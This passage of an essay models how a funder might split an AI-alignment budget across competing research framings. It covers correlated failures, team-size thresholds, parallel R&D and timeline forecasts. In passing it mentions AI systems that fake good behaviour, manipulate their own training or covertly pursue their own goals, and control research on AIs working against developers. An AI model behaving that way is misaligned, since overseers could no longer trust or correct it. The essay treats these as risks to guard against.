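If the funder spends $10 million of the budget on advocacy and divides the other $20 million between A and search in the best way, the chance of success without a halt falls from 11.6% to 8.0%. If a halt would make search ten times as productive, the advocacy is worth its cost when it raises the chance of a halt by more than about 10 percentage points. If a halt would only double the productivity of search, the advocacy would have to raise that chance by 72 points, which no $10 million campaign could plausibly do. The calculation doesn't count the value of a halt in directly preventing a catastrophe,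 which MIRI would say is most of a halt's value.

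## Whether the framings succeed and fail together

A, B and C would fail together if they all missed the core difficulty. Less drastically, two framings may share an assumption and so tend to be right or wrong together, or each may describe a different part of the problem. The three-framing example has so far assumed that exactly one framing is right. When one success is enough, no other relation between the framings would give a hedged budget a better chance of succeeding.

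### Variance and the chance of success

Correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two results move together. It is 1 for results that always match, 0 for independent ones and negative for results that tend to differ. Suppose an investor divides money equally among n assets, each with variance σ², and any two have the same correlation ρ. The portfolio's variance combines the n separate variances with a term of ρσ² for each ordered pair of assets:

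(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ²

As n grows, the first term vanishes and the variance approaches ρσ². With a correlation of 0.3, a portfolio of ten assets has 37% of the variance of a single asset and a portfolio of a hundred has 31%, but adding more assets never brings it below 30%. Edwin Elton and Martin Gruber found this pattern in real shares in 1977. The average standard deviation was 49% a year for a single share, 22% for a portfolio of twenty and still 19% for a portfolio of 400.

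An alignment funder can eliminate this kind of variance and still probably fail. Suppose three framings are equally likely to be right and exactly one is. The correlation between any two is then −0.5, and the formula gives an equal portfolio a variance of zero, because exactly a third of its money is always on the right framing. With $10 million on each framing, the funder fails 61% of the time.

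Correlation matters to this funder because it changes the chance of having no successes. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers*, Sakamoto, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) simulated 40 startups, each with a 4% chance of becoming a huge success. A startup's result depended partly on its own luck and partly on influences it shared with others, such as the state of its industry. The shared influences left the expected number of successes at 1.6, but the chance of none rose from 19.6% for independent startups to 32.4% for startups in the same industry.

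The chance of three or more successes also rose slightly, from 21.5% to 23.1%. Investors profit from those extra successes, which partly offsets the higher risk of having none, but a funder who needs only one solution to alignment gains nothing from them.

Spreading the 40 startups over five industries lowered the chance that none would succeed to 29.2%. When Sakamoto and colleagues added links through geography and founders' experience, that chance rose to 32.5%. A funder who checks only that grants go to different framings could likewise miss other links between the grants.

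### Exclusive, independent and complementary framings

Now suppose the framings are independent, so that learning whether A is right would tell the funder nothing about B or C. The credences are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and one success is enough. The overall chance of success is 1 minus the chance that all three agendas fail:

1 − [1 − 0.5(1 − e^(−a/20))] × [1 − 0.3(1 − e^(−b/20))] × [1 − 0.2(1 − e^(−c/20))]

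The best split of $30 million is about $23.5 million for A, $6.5 million for B and nothing for C. It has a 0.400 chance of success, compared with 0.388 for A alone, so the gain from hedging falls from 4.6 percentage points to 1.2. There is now a 28% chance that all three framings are wrong, in which case hedging achieves nothing, and a 25% chance that more than one is right, in which case B's success may only duplicate A's.

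B receives money only once the budget passes $16.9 million, up from $10.2 million. Hedging still helps a large funder a lot. With a $100 million budget, it adds 14 points if the framings are independent, compared with almost 33 if exactly one is right.

If B and C can be right only when A is also right, hedging is worthless at any budget, because a dollar spent on B does at most as much good as a dollar spent on A, and no good when only A is right.

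The framings might instead describe three parts of one problem, all of which must be solved. The credences then no longer matter, and the chance of success is the product of the chances of solving each part. For example, a technical method and a laboratory willing to use it are both needed. An equal split of the money gives 0.393 × 0.393 × 0.393, or 0.061. Leaving any part unfunded gives zero, so the reason to fund all three is that each is necessary, rather than to hedge between them.

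| Relation between the framings | To A | To B | To C | Chance of success, best split | Chance of success, all on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one is right | $19.5m | $9.3m | $1.2m | 0.435 | 0.388 |
| Independent | $23.5m | $6.5m | 0 | 0.400 | 0.388 |
| B and C right only if A is | $30m | 0 | 0 | 0.388 | 0.388 |
| All three parts needed | $10m | $10m | $10m | 0.061 | 0 |

Real framings are often both rivals and complements. A safe system needs a good objective (outer alignment) and has to learn it (inner alignment). People who think inner alignment is the hard part usually agree that outer alignment is necessary but expect it to be easy. If they are right, outer alignment needs little money, and the two framings are effectively rivals for funding. If both parts are hard, a funder who chooses one pays for only part of what a safe system needs.

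Even a one in five chance that all three parts are needed changes the split. If the funder otherwise expects exactly one framing to be right, the best split becomes $17.9 million for A, $8.6 million for B and $3.5 million for C, about three times what C received before.

### What economists learned from parallel research

Military planners faced a similar choice when they developed aircraft and missiles. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Nelson (1959) concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

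*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) explains the numerical example that Nelson published in 1961. A prototype of a new fighter costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design proves to be good, in which case completing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. If the design is poor, completing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. Starting with one prototype has an expected cost of $90 million and an expected time of 58 months. Starting with two and completing the better one lowers the expected cost to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months.

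Nelson assumed that the designs are independent. If they were always both good or both poor, the second prototype would add $10 million to the cost and save no time. With a correlation of ρ, the chance that at least one design is good is 0.64 − 0.24ρ, so the second prototype lowers the expected cost only if ρ is below about 0.17. If each month saved is also worth $1 million, as Nelson assumed, the second prototype is worth building if ρ is below about 0.48.

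Scherer objected that Nelson had not considered building prototypes one after another. Building up to three in turn, and stopping at the first good one, lowers the expected cost to $80.4 million but takes 65.7 months. An alignment funder could likewise back A and turn to B if A fails, provided that some test reveals A's failure while there is still time to switch.

The atomic bomb is the best-known case of parallel research. American authorities initially supported five methods of producing fissile material, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million. According to Scherer, the ranking of the methods by apparent promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943. One early favourite, the centrifuge, proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled its production plant. The material for the Hiroshima bomb came from two of the other methods used in combination, so methods that began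 as rivals turned out to be complementary.

Researchers left to themselves may not diversify their projects enough. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, two teams compete for a winner-take-all prize. If one team moves to a less similar project, the chance rises that one team will succeed where the other fails. Society benefits whichever team succeeds, but the team that moved gains nothing when its rival wins. Both teams therefore choose projects that are too much alike, and Dasgupta and Maskin concluded that academics "work on projects which are far too similar!" A funder can offset this by paying more for unusual work, if it can tell which work is unusual.

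### Why alignment agendas might fail together

Many alignment agendas assume that future AI will resemble today's. Krakovna placed research groups on a scale of how much similarity they expected, with industry safety researchers higher than those at MIRI. If a very different kind of AI becomes dominant, experimental work on feedback, debate and interpretability could lose much of its value in all three areas at the same time. Krakovna cautioned that some lessons from current systems might carry over even then.

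Shared methods also link the framings' chances of success. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the effect of correlated failures with ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

Dung and Mai then checked seven real techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI abilities or systems that learn early to fake good behaviour. Training from human feedback, training from AI feedback, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one had almost all the same weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering made a better combination, because only one of the seven conditions could defeat both. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a network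 that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

Six of the seven techniques could fail if a system learns the wrong lesson from its alignment training and behaves differently in new situations, as the CoinRun agent did. A funder who divided money among those six would support many agendas but have little protection if inner alignment turned out to be the hard part.

These ratings are the judgements of two people, who describe them as exploratory. The paper is inconsistent about some of them. One example is iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into parts that weaker AI systems can do. The table lists it as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both.

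Researchers also learn from one another. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) discusses a 2024 ethnographic study by Ahmed and colleagues, who found that the AI safety community had close-knit networks and shared jargon, and relied heavily on trust and reputation. They warned that its members might come to think too much alike. Many members also depend on the same few funders.

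AI systems that do research could make the framings more likely to fail together. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that copies of one model share training and therefore many mistakes. Ten teams with different agendas may be less independent than they look if the same model designs and interprets their experiments.

They imagine ten papers that all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave, each giving evidence that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% estimate that the system is dangerous, and each paper, if sound, halves the odds of danger. If the reader treats the papers as independent, the ten together lower the risk to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and all ten papers are worthless, the risk is about 5%.

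### Choosing agendas by their assumptions

In 2017, Krakovna proposed judging a line of research by whether it helps cover the space of reasonable assumptions. By that standard, a project can deserve funding even if it is less likely to succeed than the alternatives.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that future AI resembles today's, and that any agenda has a 50% chance of success if its assumption about this is correct. The funder already supports one agenda that assumes similarity, which has a 30% chance of success. A second agenda of the same kind has the same chance, but it adds only 15 percentage points to the chance that at least one succeeds, because the two would often succeed or fail together. An agenda that assumes future AI will be different has only a 20% chance, but it adds all 20 points because it can succeed only when the first cannot.

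This proposal depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable." If the chance that future AI will be different were 10% instead of 40%, an agenda for that case would add only 5 points. The funder would do better to support a second agenda that assumes similarity, so covering assumptions still requires credences.

Krakovna also considered how abstractly to approach a problem, whether to specify concepts directly or have the system learn them from data, and whether to build AI as a single unit or from separate parts. With two options for each of these and for similarity, there are 16 combinations. Dividing $30 million equally among them would give each less than $2 million. On the example's returns curve, the right combination would then have a 9% chance of success.

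A single project can sometimes cover more than one assumption. Krakovna suggested directly specifying obvious and stable preferences, such as wanting breathable air, and using more abstract methods to teach a system vaguer concepts, such as fairness and harm. The two approaches would overlap, since air pollution is also a form of harm, so each would give some protection if the other failed.

### When researchers converge

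If researchers from different backgrounds settle on the same approach, that could be a reason to fund it more heavily. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth said that he, Christiano and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI had ended up working on basically the same problem of what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. He called this convergent evolution because they had started from "extremely different directions", in his own case biology and economics. One reader concluded that people who find similar agendas most promising shouldn't change course merely to diversify.

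The strength of this evidence depends on how independently the researchers chose. Suppose a researcher has a 50% chance of choosing the right framing and a 25% chance of choosing each wrong one. If three researchers independently choose B, the funder's credence in it should rise from 0.3 to 0.77, and the best plan is to give B the whole $30 million. If two of them followed the third, the three choices count as one, and the credence should rise only to 0.46. The best split then gives B $16.8 million and A $13.2 million.

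Wentworth acknowledged that his views had not evolved independently of MIRI's. He had read essays associated with MIRI in college, followed its research for years and attended its summer programme in 2019. But he said that many people with as much exposure, including many MIRI employees, had not reached the same views. This weakens the suspicion that he merely absorbed them, but it also means that much of the field did not converge on them.

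Researchers can converge for reasons unrelated to the truth. Dasgupta and Maskin's competing teams choose similar projects because of how the prize works, and Wentworth himself later argued that researchers drift towards problems that are easy to make progress on. A funder should ask what else could have led researchers to the same approach before treating their agreement as evidence. Dasgupta and Maskin claim that repeating a discovery adds nothing, but they make an exception for independent confirmation. So a second team that checks a safety result may be worth funding, even though it covers no new assumption.

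### Estimating the correlation

The simplest first step is to ask people who know both framings how likely B would be if A were wrong. With credences of 0.5 in A and 0.3 in B, and C as the only other possibility, the answer should be 60% if exactly one framing is right, 30% if A and B are independent, and zero if B can be right only when A is. These answers correspond to correlations of about −0.65, 0 and 0.65. A funder should also ask whether success under A would still leave B's problem unsolved, since whether both parts are necessary can't be determined from the correlation alone.

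Venture investors can use market data. Sakamoto and colleagues estimated the links between industries, regions and types of founder from share prices between 2020 and 2025, though they acknowledged that public companies are an imperfect guide to startups. Alignment framings have no share prices, so funders must rely on cruder substitutes.

Co-authorship is one possible sign that two framings might succeed or fail together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps the connections among 4,564 researchers who had each contributed to more than one paper. A similar map could show whether the people behind two agendas work together, but not whether they make the same mistakes. It would also miss many newcomers if it left out people with a single paper.

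A funder could measure shared failures more directly by paying for tests of many alignment methods on the ten kinds of misbehaviour covered in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), and recording which methods fail on the same ones. Researchers can already measure all ten with public benchmarks or automated audits. According to the paper, such tests are only substitutes for observing misbehaviour in real use, and it did not test whether improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

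Bowkis and colleagues suggest handling assumptions that nobody can test yet with Bayesian belief networks, borrowed from safety engineering. These diagrams link each conclusion to the assumptions behind it and attach probabilities to the links. To draw one, the supporters of A and B would have to identify the assumptions they share. They might still disagree about the probabilities, but the funder would know which disagreement to investigate.

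A record of failures over several generations of AI models would do most to settle the question. Before each new generation, researchers on every agenda could write down what result would show that their method had stopped working. If methods from different framings repeatedly failed at the same time, the funder would have good evidence that their failures were correlated. But there may be too few generations left for a long record, and correlations can change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to manipulate its own training, which would undermine every result that had assumed it couldn't. Soares expects a similar sudden change at the sharp left turn. Correlations measured on current models are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

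Some mistakes about correlation have little effect. If the funder with $30 million assumes that exactly one framing is right when they are independent, the chance of success falls by only half a percentage point. But if all three parts turn out to be necessary, the same split succeeds 1.3% of the time instead of 6.1%. A funder with limited time should therefore find out whether the framings are complementary before estimating ρ precisely.

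## How much money an agenda needs before it produces anything

On the smooth returns curve used so far, the first dollar spent on a framing does more good than any later one, so even the $1.2 million that C receives in the best split is useful. In practice, an agenda might need a full team before it can make progress, in which case that money would be wasted. The Counterfactual, a blog, puts the pay of most senior machine-learning researchers at the leading AI companies at $500,000 to $1 million a year, so C's share would hire one or two of them for a year.

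An agenda's minimum viable scale is the spending below which it produces almost nothing. If agendas have such thresholds, a funder who hedges may give several agendas too little to reach them.

### Three framings with an $8 million threshold

Suppose the first $8 million spent on each framing produces nothing. That would pay five senior researchers $800,000 a year for two years. Above $8 million the old curve applies, so spending x million dollars on the right framing gives a success chance of

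1 − e^(−(x − 8)/20)

The funder with $30 million now does best by giving it all to A, for a 0.334 chance of success. Funding both A and B means paying the $8 million threshold twice, which leaves only $14 million to produce results. The best split between them, $20.1 million for A and $9.9 million for B, gives a 0.254 chance. Dividing the budget equally among all three framings puts each $2 million above its threshold and gives a 0.095 chance.

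| Budget | All on A | Best split between A and B | All three framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30m | 0.334 | 0.254 | 0.095 (equal shares) |
| $60m | 0.463 | 0.542 | 0.488 (best split) |
| $100m | 0.495 | 0.705 | 0.737 (best split) |

B is worth funding only once the budget reaches about $45 million, and C only at about $85 million. Without thresholds, those figures were $10.2 million and $26.4 million. The amount B should get also jumps, from nothing with a budget of $44 million to $17.4 million with a budget of $45 million, when the funder should cut A to $27.6 million. A small trial grant to B would be a mistake, because it would produce nothing whether or not B is right.

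The rule of equal marginal value fails here too. If A gets $20.1 million and B gets $9.9 million, the last dollar does the same good in each, but the plan is eight percentage points worse than backing A alone, so the funder has to compare whole plans.

Thresholds also undermine the cautious rules. Without thresholds, equal shares guaranteed a 39% chance of success whichever framing was right, compared with 26% for rolling a die to pick one framing. With thresholds, equal shares guarantee less than 10%, and the die gives 22%. Funding in proportion to credence gives C $6 million, which is too little to achieve anything.

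A threshold below $8 million can produce the same results. At a budget of $30 million, a threshold of about $3.3 million per framing is enough to make funding A alone the best choice. The results can also hold without a sharp threshold. If the original curve is squared, early dollars add a little and later ones add more, before returns diminish. Funding A alone then has a 0.302 chance of success, compared with 0.236 for the split that was best before.

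### What the first few million buys

Part of the money pays for researchers to talk to one another. Resolution, the alignment organisation that received Coefficient Giving's largest technical safety grant, expects its research areas to fill one another's gaps. For example, game theory might show that debate between AI systems has a safe equilibrium, while learning theory shows whether training would reach it. If separate organisations share ideas only every six months, they get six exchanges in three years.

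Newcomers also need mentors, and experiments need computing power and engineers. Work on the most advanced models may need costly security, because AI companies may not share unreleased models with a group that could leak them.

The money must also last long enough to keep people. A researcher who leaves when a grant runs out takes much of the unfinished work with them. Coefficient Giving thinks money is worth more to organisations now than the same amount in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. According to *We're building grantmaking.ai*, outsiders can't tell whether a small project is fully funded or needs $30,000 to survive another quarter.

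### Studies of group size

Funders often justify large grants by saying that research groups need a critical mass. *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) tried to measure this threshold using a 2008 exercise in which expert panels graded research at British universities. In its model, a group's output is what its members would produce alone plus a bonus for each pair who work together. A group of N people has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so output per head rises with N. It levels off at some size N_c, because nobody can keep up with an unlimited number of colleagues.

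Kenna and Berche then asked where one more researcher would add the most. Below N_c, output per head is a + bN, so total output is aN + bN² and another person adds about a + 2bN. If output per head stays flat above N_c, another person in a large group adds a + bN_c. The smaller group is therefore the better place for a new researcher when

a + 2bN > a + bN_c, or N > N_c/2

The critical mass, which they defined as N_c/2, was two people or fewer in pure mathematics, about 6 in applied mathematics and about 13 in physics. Computer science had three possible values, about 6, 16 and 25 people, which they took as a sign that the field combines several kinds of research.

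A group below critical mass still produces something. *Academic research groups* (Berche, Holovatch and colleagues, 2015), by the same researchers and two others, rejects the idea of a size below which good research is impossible, and calls the transition at critical mass "barely noticeable". Small groups still have increasing returns in its model, because the bN² term grows faster than the group. The squared curve is therefore closer to the paper's findings than the $8 million cliff, but it is still too harsh because it makes the very first dollar worthless.

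Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, found diminishing returns instead. They compared the publications of 398 British biologists who led groups averaging about seven people, including the leader. Groups twice as large published only about 48% more papers. On their best straight-line fit, a leader accounted for about ten papers over five years and each additional member for about two. They therefore favoured paying for more leaders with small groups, unless other staff cost less than a fifth as much as a leader.

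The two findings are compatible because Cook and colleagues counted the people working under one biologist, while Kenna and Berche counted all of a university's researchers in a subject. A biologist with two students may also have thirty colleagues in the same department. An alignment researcher who sets up alone has no such colleagues, so a funder who wants many small groups might do well to put them in the same building.

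The value of colleagues also depends on the field. *Research collaboration in groups and networks* scores academics on their publications. Among members of research groups, natural scientists who worked largely alone averaged 0.8 points, compared with 3.2 for all natural scientists in groups. In the humanities, those who worked largely alone averaged 4.6, compared with 3.6 for all group members in the field. Few people in any one field worked largely alone, so the figures are rough.

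None of these studies shows how much money an alignment agenda needs. Like the Canadian grant recipients, these researchers had university posts, so the studies largely miss the cost of starting from nothing. They also leave out groups that had already closed. The smallest British chemistry group had ten people, and Kenna and Berche thought most of the smaller ones had closed. The studies measured papers, citations and panel grades, which accumulate gradually. If a solution to alignment needs five results that work only together, a group that produces four may score well on all these measures without solving the problem.

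### Sixty grants or one

The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, spread its money widely. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its funders contributed £27 million (about $36 million), an average of roughly £450,000 per project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the usual range per project as £50,000 to £1 million.

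No grant of that size would pass an $8 million threshold, but many of the recipients had already passed their own thresholds. For example, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who will study how incentives and memory shape the behaviour of AI systems. Their universities provide salaries, offices and colleagues, so the grant pays only for the project's additional costs. The programme also offered cloud computing and advice from alignment researchers, which helps people new to the subject.

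The terms suit established institutions better than new ones. Under the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, payments arrive monthly in arrears and depend on milestone reports, with advances only in exceptional cases. Yale can wait for its money, but a new group without reserves may be unable to pay its staff. Recipients also can't count on a second round, since the institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

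Resolution's founders include people from the team that ran the Alignment Project, including Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist. They launched it in June 2026 to combine alignment theory with experiments and to automate as much of both as possible. Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's whole fund. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. At that size, the grant comes to $2 million to $4 million per person, including computing costs.

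According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is guaranteed and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. This arrangement is sensible for a funder who believes an agenda needs a minimum amount of money to produce anything but doesn't know how much. The guaranteed part should be enough to start the work, and the funder can keep the rest if Resolution cannot find enough good people.

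Resolution is also a kind of hedge, because it plans to give several research directors substantial freedom to pursue different agendas while sharing engineers, security and fundraising. If such an organisation could pay the $8 million fixed cost once for both A and B, the funder with $30 million would spend $16.1 million on A and $5.9 million on B beyond that shared cost. The chance of success would be 0.353, compared with 0.334 from funding A alone, so sharing fixed costs can make hedging worthwhile again.

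Housing agendas in one organisation saves money but makes them less independent, because they also share leaders, tools and a single main funder. All of Resolution's agendas also assume that theory can give good reasons for confidence before anyone builds superintelligence. Resolution thinks safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and worries that its own research could do the same. The Alignment Project's sixty teams are less likely to copy one another, but many may be too small or too new to the subject to get far.

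### Different thresholds for different work

The figure for pure mathematics suggests that a lone theorist needs little beyond time and someone to talk to. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the Long-Term Future Fund as giving $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. With grants of that size, the $30 million funder could support at least 150 theorists. The example's threshold would not apply to them individually, but it might still apply to their agenda if none of them can finish the work alone.

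Small empirical teams also need engineers and computing power, but they can learn a lot from small open models. An established team can spend far more. For example, Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which tests how developers could control AI systems that might be working against them.

Money may not be enough for work on the most advanced models. OpenAI has acknowledged that independent researchers often struggle to do research that depends on such models and large amounts of computing. A company can refuse access however much a funder offers, and Resolution notes that governments or others may also have a say in who gets it. A funder who favours theory can hire theorists, but one whose favourite framing requires experiments inside the training of frontier models may have to persuade a company to do them.

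### Whether AI research agents lower the threshold

If AI agents can do the work of a team, an agenda might need far less money to start. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had five agents at a time work on a measurable problem, such as deception or flattery, for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on small models. Each test used one advanced chip for about half an hour.

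An agent cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. A full run by five agents would cost up to $960, plus the cost of the chips. Researchers had up to eight hours to develop each idea, so a single human idea could cost $1,200. On each of the seven problems for which people had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

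The comparison is biased towards the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But a funder can buy 150 attempts, so the agents still have a cost advantage. They also didn't seem to need a senior researcher's direction. Thirty runs that started from human ideas did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own.

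Even the agents seem to benefit from sharing results. On flattery, they closed 23% of the gap when they could see one another's results and 17% when they couldn't, although each figure comes from a single run. Adding four agents to one costs only $16 an hour, so this kind of work can reach critical mass cheaply.

This applies only to problems that people already know how to measure. People chose and checked the benchmarks, and the agents would have had nothing to improve without those benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to appear only after an AI system has worked for days, which would make each test much slower and more expensive. They did try a stronger model, using Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the early version reached a safety score of 65%, close to the released model's 72%. An independent team with the same budget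 could not have repeated this without Anthropic's unreleased model.

In theoretical work, the bottleneck may shift from producing results to checking them. Bowkis and colleagues warn that training agents to satisfy human reviewers leaves the mistakes those reviewers are least likely to catch. They also say people are bad at supervising how resources are divided among research directions, so a funder can't safely let an agent choose among A, B and C. Irving and Jacob Pfau, two of Resolution's founders, helped write that paper but are still betting on automation. They hope that using theory and experiments to check each other will catch more errors.

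Resolution expects successful automation to cost more overall. It originally sought $100 million to $150 million, and was preparing to raise at least ten times as much if it could show that many automated investigations worked in parallel. Agents could therefore lower the sum an agenda needs to start while raising the sum it can use well. Needing less to start strengthens the case for hedging, but if returns also diminish more slowly, that gives funders a reason to put more into A before funding anything else.

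Automation may also lower the thresholds of some framings but not others. If it removed B's threshold but left A's at $8 million, the $30 million funder should move $5.9 million from A to B, even though their credences hadn't changed. That change would be a good reason to fund B but not evidence that B is right, and a funder who sees agents produce many results on B could easily confuse the two.

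### When people are scarcer than money

The essay in The Counterfactual argues that alignment research can't absorb billions of dollars, because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. It proposes spending the money on media campaigns and political organisations instead. Coefficient Giving's recent grants show that research can absorb hundreds of millions, at least when established teams expand, but an unfamiliar framing may have no established team.

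Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found AI safety organisations, describes top talent as the bottleneck to progress. Wen, Qiu and colleagues likewise report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising research directions than researchers. Resolution found too few experienced people available for founding teams, and conceded that recruiting them might make the shortage worse. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, so others will have to train its future staff.

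Money cannot quickly overcome a shortage of experienced researchers. Suppose agendas A and B each need eight of them to produce anything, and only twelve people could do either job. Even if both agendas were generously funded, at least one would be short-staffed, and an even split would leave both without enough people. Higher salaries could attract researchers from AI companies, but if the funder's two teams bid for the same twelve people, pay would rise without adding anyone.

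Grantmakers are scarce too, although people dispute how much this delays spending. The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* by naming five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well immediately. He asked why Coefficient Giving needed more staff to fund them. Muehlhauser answered that such organisations might want other donors, have uses for the money that fell below Coefficient's standard, or be waiting for someone to investigate them. He added that his staff spend much of their time finding gaps and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far longer than judging applications.

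Both could be right, because expanding a known organisation takes less of a grantmaker's time than creating a new one. The shortage therefore affects unfamiliar framings most. It also gives funders a practical minimum grant size. The Counterfactual reports that three investigators placed $140 million in a year for Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, or about $47 million each. If a $50,000 grant takes even a hundredth as much work as a $50 million one, an investigator trying to place that much money will rarely consider it. A lone theorist may therefore need too little money for a large foundation to fund.

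## Whether the research can finish in time

Hiring and training a team takes years, and alignment research has little value if it arrives after the AI systems it was meant for. An agenda's lead time is the time from funding it to producing results that developers can use. A framing can be right and still be a poor investment if its agenda has too long a lead time.

To allow for this, the funder multiplies each credence by the chance that the agenda's results arrive before anyone needs them. If p is the credence in a framing and T is that chance, spending x million dollars contributes

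p × T × (1 − e^(−x/20))

to the overall chance of success. Suppose A will certainly finish in time, while B and C each have an even chance. Their weights are then 0.5 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.1 for C. The best split of the $30 million becomes $27.0 million for A, $3.0 million for B and nothing for C, with a 0.391 chance of success. Backing A alone gives 0.388, so lateness has cut the gain from hedging from 4.6 percentage points to 0.3.

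If the risk of finishing too late were the same for A, B and C, it would not change the best split of funding. The same is true of the chance that all three framings miss the core difficulty.

### How far the forecasts differ

Forecasters disagree by decades about when the results will be needed. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define its arrival as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

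The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May, the institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. It asked when most of its panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039.

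Some of the gap comes from the definitions. A company could have such a system internally long before it was on sale at that price and before a panel agreed that it qualified. The date the company first has the system probably matters more for alignment, because the company could use a superhuman AI researcher to build its successors. But the definitions cannot explain most of the gap, since beating top experts at virtually everything is a more demanding standard than the panel's.

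The recent record favours the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress most. Experts did better but still underestimated it. In the panel's own survey, for example, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

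The AI Futures Project was also surprised. Its November update relies mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given under a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved one member's date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A funder who adjusted the budget after every update would have changed it several times in one year.

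The table gives the best split if A is certain to finish in time and B and C are not.

| Chance that B and C finish in time | A forecast that implies this chance | To A | To B | To C | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No deadline | $19.5m | $9.3m | $1.2m | 0.435 |
| 80% | Results due in 2039, on the expert panel's dates | $22.3m | $7.7m | 0 | 0.413 |
| 65% | Results due at the end of 2027, on the AI Futures Project's most cautious figure | $24.4m | $5.6m | 0 | 0.400 |
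| 50% | The same, on the middle of its range | $27.0m | $3.0m | 0 | 0.391 |
| 35% | The same, on its most aggressive figure | $30m | 0 | 0 | 0.388 |

C gets no funding if the chance of finishing in time is below about 84%, and B gets none below about 37%. On the panel's dates, B should still get a quarter of the budget even if it takes until 2039. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, B could get nothing even if it needs only a year.

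### How long alignment research has taken

A year would be very fast by past standards. Training with human feedback took about four and a half years to get from an early demonstration, a simulated backflip in 2017, to general use. OpenAI made models trained this way the default in its API in January 2022, after more than a year of testing with customers. Analytics India Magazine reported that this was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product.

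Mechanistic interpretability took a little longer. Chris Olah and colleagues published their influential work on circuits inside neural networks in early 2020. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reported in September 2025 that the company had used tools from the field for the first time to help evaluate a new model's safety.

These examples are all successes, so they make alignment research look faster than it is. Agent foundations, which MIRI took up as formal mathematics in about 2013, has no comparable use yet. The successful researchers also had colleagues, computing power and an employer with a product to improve, which a newly funded group may lack. Anyone who shares Soares's view of the core difficulty would also consider reaching a product a low standard. However, AI agents can now test ideas in hours on problems that people know how to measure, so future lead times for that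 kind of work may be much shorter.

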